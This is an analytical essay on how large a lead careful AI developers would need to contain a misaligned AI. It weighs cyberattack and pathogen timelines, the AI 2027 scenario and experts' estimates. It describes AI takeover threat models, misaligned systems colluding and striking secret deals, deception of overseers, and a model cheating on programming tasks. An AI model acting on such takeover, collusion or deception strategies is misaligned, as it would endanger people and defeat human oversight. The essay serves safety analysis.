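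A single route may also be enough to cause a catastrophe but not a takeover. A pathogen could kill a large part of humanity, but an AI that released one while it still needed people to run power stations and make chips would also harm itself. This gives some protection against an AI that wants to survive and gain power, but none against one that doesn't care what happens afterwards.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

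If the defenders have to be far stronger in every area, containment looks nearly hopeless. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses a much more encouraging argument from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. People could then divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could follow a plan similar to whatever the AI uses to get rich or powerful. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, each should end up with about as much as the AI does, and people as a whole should keep about 99 per cent.

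On this view, the defenders need most of the resources, and aligned systems that are about as good as the misaligned one at using them, but they don't need a long lead.

However, the 99 per cent is an average. It could describe a guaranteed 99 per cent share, or a 99 per cent chance of keeping everything and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. These two cases are very different for containment, because losing everything is the catastrophe that the defenders want to prevent.

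The argument is weakest against an attacker that is indifferent to destruction. Suppose a misaligned system values control of the whole world at 100, its present 1 per cent share at 1, and the destruction of everything, itself included, at 0. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of putting it in control and a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything is worth 10 to it, so it prefers attacking to keeping its share. People could copy the attack, but they would be giving up 99 per cent of the world for a 10 per cent chance at all of it. Taylor's argument is about games in which players compete for shares of a fixed total, but here one player can destroy the total.

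The defenders also need to know about the attacker to copy its methods. With 99 per cent of the resources, they could easily destroy a small hidden system, but only if they knew that it existed and where it was. They also can't copy theft or blackmail without breaking the law. Any alignment tax also makes the defenders' resources less effective.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, objected that people make mistakes, that an AI which respects their wishes may carry out those mistakes, and that people can't copy a plan too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people needn't choose the plan themselves, because they could ask an aligned AI to gain resources and keep those resources under their control. This AI would know as much as the misaligned ones about which resources are useful. But Christiano added that the argument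 could also fail because some people may hand their resources to a misaligned AI when it seems like a good idea at the time.

Christiano's reply is fairly convincing if the aligned AI is as capable as the misaligned one and people listen to it. Strategy-stealing is then a good argument that a misaligned system can't slowly outcompete everybody else from a small base. It applies much less to a sudden attack, where the outcome depends on how quickly each side can act.

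### How long cyberattacks and repairs take

AISI builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

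Eight months later, two OpenAI models broke into a much harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both did so in every completed run without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Experts had spent five months building the network, and AISI expected it to hold for some time, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

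GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for about $50,000, and with enough chips could attack them all at once. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

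Real attacks would probably take longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that in the test, OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a network is also only part of a catastrophic attack. The attacker has to find systems whose failure would do lasting harm, get into enough of them, and stay hidden until it is ready. Five hours is therefore only a rough guide to how long one step of the attack would take.

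Defenders can also do some of their work quickly. Over two weeks, AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real ones, including an error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The British government has also held weekly sessions in which staff used AI to search public government code for flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

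AISI controls its own platform and can change it at once, but most software runs on computers that belong to other people, who may not install fixes promptly. Landolt and colleagues assumed in their model that installation takes about nine weeks. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, and the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers in May, 59 days later. A better AI could have written the fix sooner, but the owners of those computers hadn't installed the one that was already available.

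Nine weeks is almost 300 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The comparison is a little unfair, because one repair can protect millions of computers and the run broke into a single network. But it suggests that defenders gain more from a lead in time than from a better system, at least until they can install repairs automatically. A system no better than the attacker's may be enough if the defenders find the flaws nine weeks before the attacker can use them, but even a much better system may not help if both sides find the flaws on the same day.

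Defenders who miss a flaw can still notice the intruder and disconnect the network, but they have to do so within hours. Aligned AI could watch a network constantly and react in seconds if its owners let it shut systems down without asking first. AISI's published results on these two networks don't show how well that would work, because nobody was defending the networks.

### How long it takes to stop a pathogen

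In biology, the slow part of the defence comes after the scientific work. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and within about two days Moderna had designed a vaccine. Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, in December, almost 11 months after the genome appeared. Half of the world's population had received a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after that.

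COVID-19 spread much faster. China reported the first cluster of cases at the end of December 2019, and by 11 March 2020 the World Health Organization had counted cases in 114 countries. An engineered pathogen might spread faster or more slowly, and no one knows how long a misaligned system would need to prepare it.

If an AI had designed the Covid-19 vaccine instantly, it would have saved about two days out of 22 months. The rest of the time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if they achieve it, the total would be about 14 months if distribution took as long as it did for Covid-19.

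A lead also helps less against pathogens than the condition for a timely defence suggests, because that condition assumes that defenders can start work as soon as they have a trustworthy system. But they can't make a vaccine against a particular pathogen until they know what it is, which may be after the attacker has released it. To get much benefit from a two-year lead, a careful developer would have to spend it on defences that work against almost any pathogen, such as protective equipment, early detection, spare factories and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

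A vaccine that spreads from person to person could shorten distribution. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists this as a possible use of AI, but questions whether it would be legal or whether people would accept it. A misaligned system would not need legal approval or public acceptance to release a pathogen.

Against a biological attack, defenders mostly need physical resources. If producing and distributing masks takes a year, an AI ten times as capable as the attacker's won't make up for the shortage. Defenders who already have enough protective equipment might contain an otherwise catastrophic outbreak even if their AI is weaker than the attacker's.

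### An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one

One of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario in which an aligned AI faces a misaligned rival. In mid-2026, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2027, OpenBrain discovers that its best system is misaligned and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, makes AI research 20 times as fast as it would be with people alone, compared with 70 times for the old system. By December 2027, safety work has used up OpenBrain's lead, and the two companies' systems are about equally capable.

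OpenBrain regains its lead by acquiring more chips. The President forces the next five American AI companies to stop their projects and sell it most of their computing power. Its share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. In February 2028, OpenBrain's system speeds up AI research 200-fold, and DeepCent's does so 150-fold. American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40 per cent.

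The fivefold advantage is close to America's estimated lead over China in total AI computing power, but OpenBrain gets its half only because the government takes computing power from its competitors. A six-month lead also looks generous. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a world where two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain spent several months rebuilding its system in that world, it would fall well behind both of them unless they slowed down too.

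OpenBrain's American system, Safer-4, is stronger than its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, but never defeats it. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers a deal. They will divide the resources in space roughly in proportion to their power, so Safer-4 will get most of them. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do more or less what it likes there. Safer-4 truthfully reports the conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government that the two sides have negotiated an ordinary peace treaty.

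Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third one, Consensus-1, mainly to enforce the deal, along with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips gradually, so that neither gains an advantage by breaking the deal halfway through. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, anybody who wanted to break the deal would first have to win a civil war. This is an answer to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's worry that a stronger side can't make believable promises, but it depends on technology that nobody has built. DeepCent-2 also helps design the AI meant to restrain it, which gives it an opportunity to cheat.

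The bargain mostly counts as containment by the definition used here, because it prevents a catastrophe, people survive, and in the United States they stay in charge of their AI. In 2030, however, the Chinese government's own AI systems help overthrow it in a bloodless coup, and the world ends up with a federal government under American control. Kokotajlo and colleagues emphasise that the scenario is a forecast and not a recommendation.

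The bargain works largely because of DeepCent-2's goals. An AI that wanted Earth's land and energy would have demanded much more, and one willing to risk destruction might not have bargained at all. The bargain also works only if Safer-4 is aligned, and OpenBrain's researchers disagree about whether it is, because AI systems wrote most of the tests. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and two misaligned AIs make a similar deal with nobody representing people. They also build Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

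## What pessimists and optimists estimate, and why they differ

Few people have given a numerical estimate of the lead that careful developers would need. The estimates range from no lead to more than a year, and some are ratios of computing power instead of lengths of time. They are hard to compare because some people estimated how long the lead must be and others estimated how long it is likely to be.

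### The case that realistic leads are too short

The best-known pessimists are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who in 2025 published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As it applies to containment, their argument has four premises:

1. A careful developer needs to reach AGI more than a year before its rivals.
2. Actual leads are shorter than that.
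3. Nobody can finish aligning a system in the time that a shorter lead allows.
4. A system strong enough to stop every rival is itself extremely dangerous.

The one-year figure comes from an unsigned, undated note that accompanies Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in July 2017. The note describes what he and Yudkowsky expect. According to the note, humanity needs a developer that cares a great deal about safety, can keep its discoveries secret, and has so many more resources than its rivals that it can "hope to reach AGI with more than a year of lead time". The note gives no reason for the one-year threshold.

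Soares imagined a company that could have a system improving itself within a year if it ignored the risks, and listed 17 kinds of problem that might force it to stop and rebuild. For example, the programmers might want an alarm for when the system thinks about deceiving them, but find that they can't read its thoughts. They might have no way to give it a goal for which they lack training data. Untangling its parts so that they can safely change one of them could take many months, and some repairs might stop working once the system became more capable. Soares later commented that even this list could give too hopeful an impression. He expects developers to see signs that their system wants to kill everybody and have no idea how to change it.

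All this work is part of S, the safety delay in the condition for containment. If three such problems are solved one after another, at four months each, S is 12 months. If the defence takes nine months to build and the attack takes two to prepare, the careful developer needs a lead of more than 19 months (12 + 9 − 2).

But Soares mostly pictured people making these repairs. If AI sped up safety research as much as Greenblatt estimates it could, a year of this work might take less than two and a half months. So the one-year figure looks too high if developers can trust AI with the repairs, and perhaps too low if they can't.

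The premise about actual leads fits present evidence well. Yudkowsky once guessed that two years after the first developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If those five gained it at even intervals, the second developer would be about five months behind the first. The best open-weight models are now three or four months behind the best closed ones, and the leading closed developers may be only weeks apart.

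However, these leads come from a race that nobody has seriously tried to slow down. Greenblatt thinks a project with US government support could be one to three years ahead, and a follower that mostly copies would fall behind if the leader gave it nothing to copy. The premise is much stronger as a description of 2026 than as a prediction of what governments would do after a serious scare.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the claim that alignment must take too long. It suggests starting with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a person a year. Developers would ask that AI to build a slightly better one that they could trust with two-year projects, the new AI would build the next, and so on, so that no AI would have to align one much more intelligent than itself.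 If developers could run 10,000 trustworthy AI researchers at ten times human speed, they would get 25,000 researcher-years in three months.

The author concedes that this may help less than it seems to. If each discovery depends on the one before, extra researchers don't help much, and three months at ten times human speed equal only two and a half years at human speed. One reader objected that the plan is circular, because somebody has to judge whether the first AI's alignment research is any good. That is much harder than checking whether a program works, and Claude was still cheating on programming tasks that take a person an hour. The author replied that people need to check only the first system, because each trusted system can check the next.

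That reply reduces the problem but does not solve it. The model that OpenAI shelved in September 2026 reportedly tried to deceive researchers in tests, so even the first step isn't yet secure. Still, nobody has shown that it is impossible, and the essay seems right that the argument does not support the probability of more than 98 per cent it attributes to Yudkowsky.

The last premise rests partly on a passage in the book about using AI to solve alignment, not to stop rival projects. The reply quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that "a merely human-level AI wouldn't be able to solve the problem either". They think solving it would take an AI more capable than humanity's geniuses, which nobody could trust until alignment was solved. The same argument applies to stopping every rival if that takes a single AI that capable, since an AI that could find and disable every secret project in the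 world would be very dangerous if misaligned.

Containment may not need such a system, though. Defenders could use many AIs that are each good at one job, such as repairing software or detecting pathogens, and leave it to governments to shut down dangerous projects. This approach is much less dangerous but slower, so the premise about short leads matters more.

### Why a majority of good AIs might lose

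Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is pessimistic for a different reason. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds to the argument that if everybody had an AGI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because most people are good. He says a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI. He also doubts that a majority of good AIs would find countermeasures in time, since a misaligned minority could choose a kind of attack that strongly favours the attacker.

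His main example is a biological weapon. A misaligned system could develop one in secret and release it all at once, and the disease would spread exponentially while defenders looked for a cure. Armies seldom use such weapons because the disease might infect their own side and could mutate to resist a cure prepared in advance, but this risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

Bengio doesn't estimate how large a majority defenders would need. If his example is right, a larger majority may not help much, because a thousand AIs looking for a vaccine can't speed up clinical trials or factories a thousandfold.

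The best reply is that defenders can act before an attack. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it another threefold, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system another 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would reduce transmission 18-fold. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then reach fewer than one on average, and would die out.

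These are rough guesses, but they show that Bengio's argument is strong if the misaligned system attacks before these defences are in place, and much weaker if it attacks afterwards. One reader of Buterin's essay thought that too few people would bother to prepare, and that the attacker could poison the water and send out drones at the same time.

### The case that aligned systems would win

The optimists' argument also has four premises:

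1. Aligned systems will be far more numerous than misaligned ones and will have most of the computing power.
2. Progress will be gradual.
3. Defences will improve along with attacks.
4. A misaligned system will start from a weak position.

Few optimists rely on all four, and those who share a premise often have different reasons for it.

**Numbers and computing power.** Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks the damage a misaligned AI can do depends on how strong it is compared with everybody else. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its more than 50 nuclear weapons. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger.

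Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power and divides its uses into attack, defence and ordinary business. The world spends far more on police, armies and safety than criminals and rogue states spend on attacks. He thinks the world can stay about as safe as it is now if aligned AI keeps a similar advantage. He also expects the resources needed for an attack to rise steeply with its size, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing as many in small attacks.

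Barak's essay doesn't specify a safe ratio, but he suggested in the comments that defenders with the intelligence of 5,000 biologists would have a good chance against attackers with the intelligence of 50. A reader, apparently Greenblatt, replied that the defenders might need an advantage of well over 100 to 1. His example was mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, so immune systems might not recognise them. Even 5,000 experts might not stop them from killing 30 per cent of humanity, partly because the bacteria could also kill most large plants. Another reader doubted that 50 experts could make such bacteria at all.

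Whether the world can use 100 chips for defence for every one used for attack depends on who the reckless developer is. The secret project in *AI 2040* has one chip for every 200 used openly for AI research. If it used all its chips for attack, the others would have to devote half of theirs to defence to reach 100 to 1, which seems unlikely before an emergency. If the reckless developer had China's whole stock of chips, the United States would have an advantage of only about five to one. Barak recognises part of this problem and wants developers to devote a fixed and fairly large share of their computing power to safety at all times.

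Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that defenders would need no advantage. In a 2019 exchange with Bengio and others, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he argued that people could build a second machine just to neutralise a dangerous superintelligence. According to The Next Web (2019), he claimed that this machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

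The optimists' weakest argument is that a defensive AI could specialise, as a chess program does. A chess program can specialise because its rules don't change, but a defensive AI has to deal with whatever attack the other system chooses, which is a very general task. LeCun told Perrigo of TIME in January 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down bad ones, much as police and armies deal with people. This assumes the careful side already has the capability lead that it needs to get.

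Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, hopes that developers with safe systems will join together until they outnumber the others, and then use safety standards and monitoring to slow or stop them. He thinks a small lead could grow, because safe AI would help with all of this. A careful company several months ahead of everyone else could do a huge amount of automated safety research and gather strong evidence of the danger. But he presents such a lead as one of several things that would help, and does not say that several months are necessary or enough.

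In the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that if effective compute grows at least fourfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the others' resources can reach their current level of danger within one or two years. Excluding it from the cooperating group therefore delays the danger but doesn't remove it. Barak could answer that the others would still be 16 times as strong by then. This works if danger depends on relative strength, but not if the small developer can by then make something that nobody can defend against.

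The optimists mean very different things by "gradual" progress. Barak expected AI to reach the technical level of AGI within two to four years of early 2025, but not at any single moment. Karnofsky accepts that there may be only months between roughly human-level AI and far more capable systems, but thinks this could be long enough for human-level AI to do a lot of safety work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt inventions slowly. They think the world should become more resilient instead of preparing for a sudden superintelligence. They don't estimate how large a lead careful developers would need.

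Slow adoption of AI gives defenders more time if the attacker also needs ordinary businesses to adopt it. It may leave defenders worse off if the attacker needs only its own computers. In the WannaCry attack, for example, many computers were vulnerable because their owners had been slow to install a patch.

Buterin recognises that progress might not be gradual. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that accelerating growth would widen a leader's advantage and that a single sudden discovery would be the worst case. Either would help containment only if the careful developer were ahead.

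**Better defences.** Buterin relies mainly on defence. He expects slower progress than *AI 2027* describes, but accepts its pace for the sake of argument. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He also expects programmers to use AI to find the flaws in critical software before they release it. People could resist manipulation with the help of their own AI, nearly as clever as the one trying to persuade them.

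These defences work only under three conditions. At least some of the people or AIs in charge of local security must be outside the leading AI's control. The leading AI must not be able to hack and disable everybody's defences at once. And it must not control public debate so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin concludes that defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead. He worries about efforts to put a single careful developer in front, because the rest of the world would have no protection if that developer's AI were misaligned.

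In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo posted, several people questioned whether anybody would build the defences. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before such cases appeared. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, noted that all the best AIs in *AI 2027* are on the same side, so they could refuse to develop a crucial defence or develop it badly. Demski's point applies less to containment, where the careful developer has an aligned system. Yudkowsky's still applies fully, because somebody would have to pay for the defences even if an aligned AI could design them, such as air filters for every school.

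Defenders also have to deal with every dangerous technology that AI makes possible. One of Barak's readers expected about a century of technological progress in five years, including several new ways to destroy civilisation. If there were ten such technologies and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of coping with each, their chance of coping with all ten would be about 60 per cent.

A misaligned system that has escaped onto rented computers would begin with little money, few chips and no legal rights. The strategy-stealing argument shows why it would struggle to overtake everybody else gradually. But a misaligned AI that hasn't escaped might be in a much better position. Kokotajlo expects the greatest danger to come from an AI that its developer and government wrongly trust and have put in charge of factories, robots and drones. If the reckless developer is a large company or a government,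 its AI may not start from a weak position.

Several misaligned systems might also work together. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thought they could overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Tom Davidson replied that any one of them might do better by reporting the others to people, who can offer deals that courts will enforce. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or be able to tell which AI was lying.

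Even the optimists are not very confident. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds that things would go well if people remained reckless.

### Could an aligned system be behind?

The most useful disagreement about numbers is between Kokotajlo and Davidson, because each gave a figure for the same situation, in which an aligned AI arrives after the misaligned one.

Kokotajlo feared that the aligned AI would lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger system could think of an attack the defenders had missed or sabotage their defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than that. Davidson answered that a six-month lag seemed fine, because an AI takeover and the large-scale construction of physical infrastructure would both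 take years.

### The estimates compared

The table includes estimates from earlier sections. A dash means that the person gave no number.

| Who and when | Lead or ratio | Measure | Takeoff speed assumed | Requirement or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Yudkowsky, list from 2017, note undated | More than one year ahead | Time | Self-improvement possible within a year | Requirement |
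| Bengio, undated | – | – | Perhaps months from AGI to superintelligence | Doubts that a majority is enough |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | 0.3 to 3 years ahead | Time | 10 to 100 times as fast as the industrial era | Leads he thought common, and perhaps enough to dominate |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Two years ahead, not two months | Time | An intelligence explosion | Requirement for a six-month safety pause |
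| Greenblatt, 2025 | Two to nine months ahead | Time | None stated | Description of a leading company's position |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Six months behind is too far, three is more hopeful | Time | Very fast | Limit on how late an aligned AI can be |
| Davidson, 2025 | Six months behind is acceptable | Time | Years for physical change | Limit on how late an aligned AI can be |
| Barak, 2025 | 100 to 1 | Expert work, standing in for computing power | Gradual, with AGI-level skills in two to four years | Example of a good chance |
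| Greenblatt, apparently, 2025 | Well over 100 to 1 | Expert work in biology | None stated | Possible requirement |
| LeCun, 2019 | About 1 to 1 | Computing power | None stated | Claimed to be enough |
| Karnofsky, 2023 | Several months ahead | Time | Possibly months | Helpful, but not a requirement |
| Buterin, 2025 | – | – | That of *AI 2027*, for argument's sake | Nobody should get very far ahead |
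| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | – | – | Decades | No estimate of a lead |

These figures are judgements by people who have thought about the problem, and several come from informal comments. None comes from an experiment or a detailed calculation.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the 100-to-1 advantage in Barak's example equals roughly two years of progress, which is more than the one-year lead the pessimists call for. Barak is more optimistic because he thinks the world could plausibly have such an advantage, while the pessimists doubt that any careful developer will have even a one-year lead.

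### Disagreements about facts

The most important factual disagreement is about how long an attack would take. Davidson expects a takeover to require years of construction, while the pathogen attack Bengio describes would require only a secret laboratory. Both may be right about different attacks, but defenders have to be ready for the quickest one that could cause a catastrophe.

Whether danger depends on relative or absolute strength may also vary with the type of attack. In computer security, relative strength is very important, because a flaw is useless once the defenders have fixed it. The danger from pathogens is closer to depending on an absolute threshold, because a small group that can make one is dangerous even if its opponents are a thousand times as capable, unless those opponents have already used that capability to build defences.

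Barak and his critic, apparently Greenblatt, also disagree about how quickly attacks get harder as they get larger. Barak guessed that killing 99 per cent of humanity would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90 per cent, while the critic guessed about twice as hard. Neither had data, and Barak pointed out that he is not a biologist. But they were closer to agreement than these figures suggest. The critic thought that people might win a war even against a substantially more capable AI, and that defence would not be at a great disadvantage in the long run. He added that this might require extreme measures, such as having everybody live in sealed laboratories like those used for the most dangerous germs.

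People also disagree about how long alignment takes and whether AI can do most of that work. This disagreement is probably the easiest to make progress on before a crisis, because developers can measure how well AI does safety research but can't safely test a real attack on civilisation.

### Disagreements about what counts as success

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because pessimists and optimists give the careful developer different tasks. For Soares and Yudkowsky, it has to make the world permanently safe from every less careful group. That takes a longer lead than surviving one attack from one system, which is closer to what Barak and LeCun have in mind.

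Buterin thinks weaker defences might be enough. He accepts that a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous even with good defences, but an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to attack if the attack had a high chance of failing even partly. Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's measures could prevent a quick and total victory, but doesn't agree that they would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. In his example, France could protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

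The number of deaths matters as well. Barak's critic remarked that defeating a misaligned AI would be little comfort after it had killed 90 per cent of humanity, and Barak agreed. An attack that leaves survivors may also decide who controls the future. If an AI starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 per cent of everybody else's without losing its own, it then has twice as much as all the survivors together.

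People also disagree about bargains with misaligned AIs. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an aligned AI and a misaligned one divide up space and people survive, which many would call a success. Finnveden regards giving AIs a large share of all future resources as a serious loss, even if it prevents a takeover. Someone who shares this view would want a lead long enough to make such a bargain unnecessary.

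### How one assumption can reverse the answer

The required lead is the safety delay plus the defence time minus the attack time (S + D − A). The first row of the table below gives invented values for a fairly optimistic view, in which a takeover takes two years because the AI first has to build factories and robots. Each of the other rows changes one value from the first row.

| Assumption | S | D | A | Lead required |
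|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover takes two years | 4 months | 9 months | 24 months | None, and the careful developer can be almost 11 months behind |
| The attacker needs only a laboratory | 4 months | 9 months | 2 months | More than 11 months |
| The defence needs new equipment in most buildings | 4 months | 36 months | 24 months | More than 16 months |
| Alignment takes two years | 24 months | 9 months | 24 months | More than 9 months |

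Any one of these changes is enough to make today's leads too short. It is harder to make them long enough by improving safety research alone. With a two-month attack, even instant safety work would only reduce the required lead from 11 months to seven.

Suppose the aligned AI is six months behind, including the time spent on its safety work. By the same formula, its defence will be ready in time only if the attack takes at least six months longer to prepare than the defence. If timing were all that mattered, Kokotajlo and Davidson would have to believe that it does. If the attack takes 24 months to prepare and the defence takes nine, the defence is ready nine months early. If the attack takes two months, the misaligned AI strikes four months before the aligned one exists.

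Davidson's point that physical construction takes years does not by itself show that a late defence can succeed. If the takeover and the defence each take three years, an aligned AI that starts six months late finishes six months late. Davidson's argument also requires the defence to be a smaller job than the takeover. Buterin thinks it is, and compares the defender's task of installing filters with the attacker's task of covering the countryside in factories.

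Kokotajlo's view may be closer to Davidson's than it looks. If the defenders can be three months behind but not six, the attack must take between three and six months longer than the defence. Davidson's view requires a difference of more than six months. A modest change in either estimate could bring them into agreement, though it would not address Kokotajlo's other worry, that a more capable system might find an attack the defenders had never thought of.
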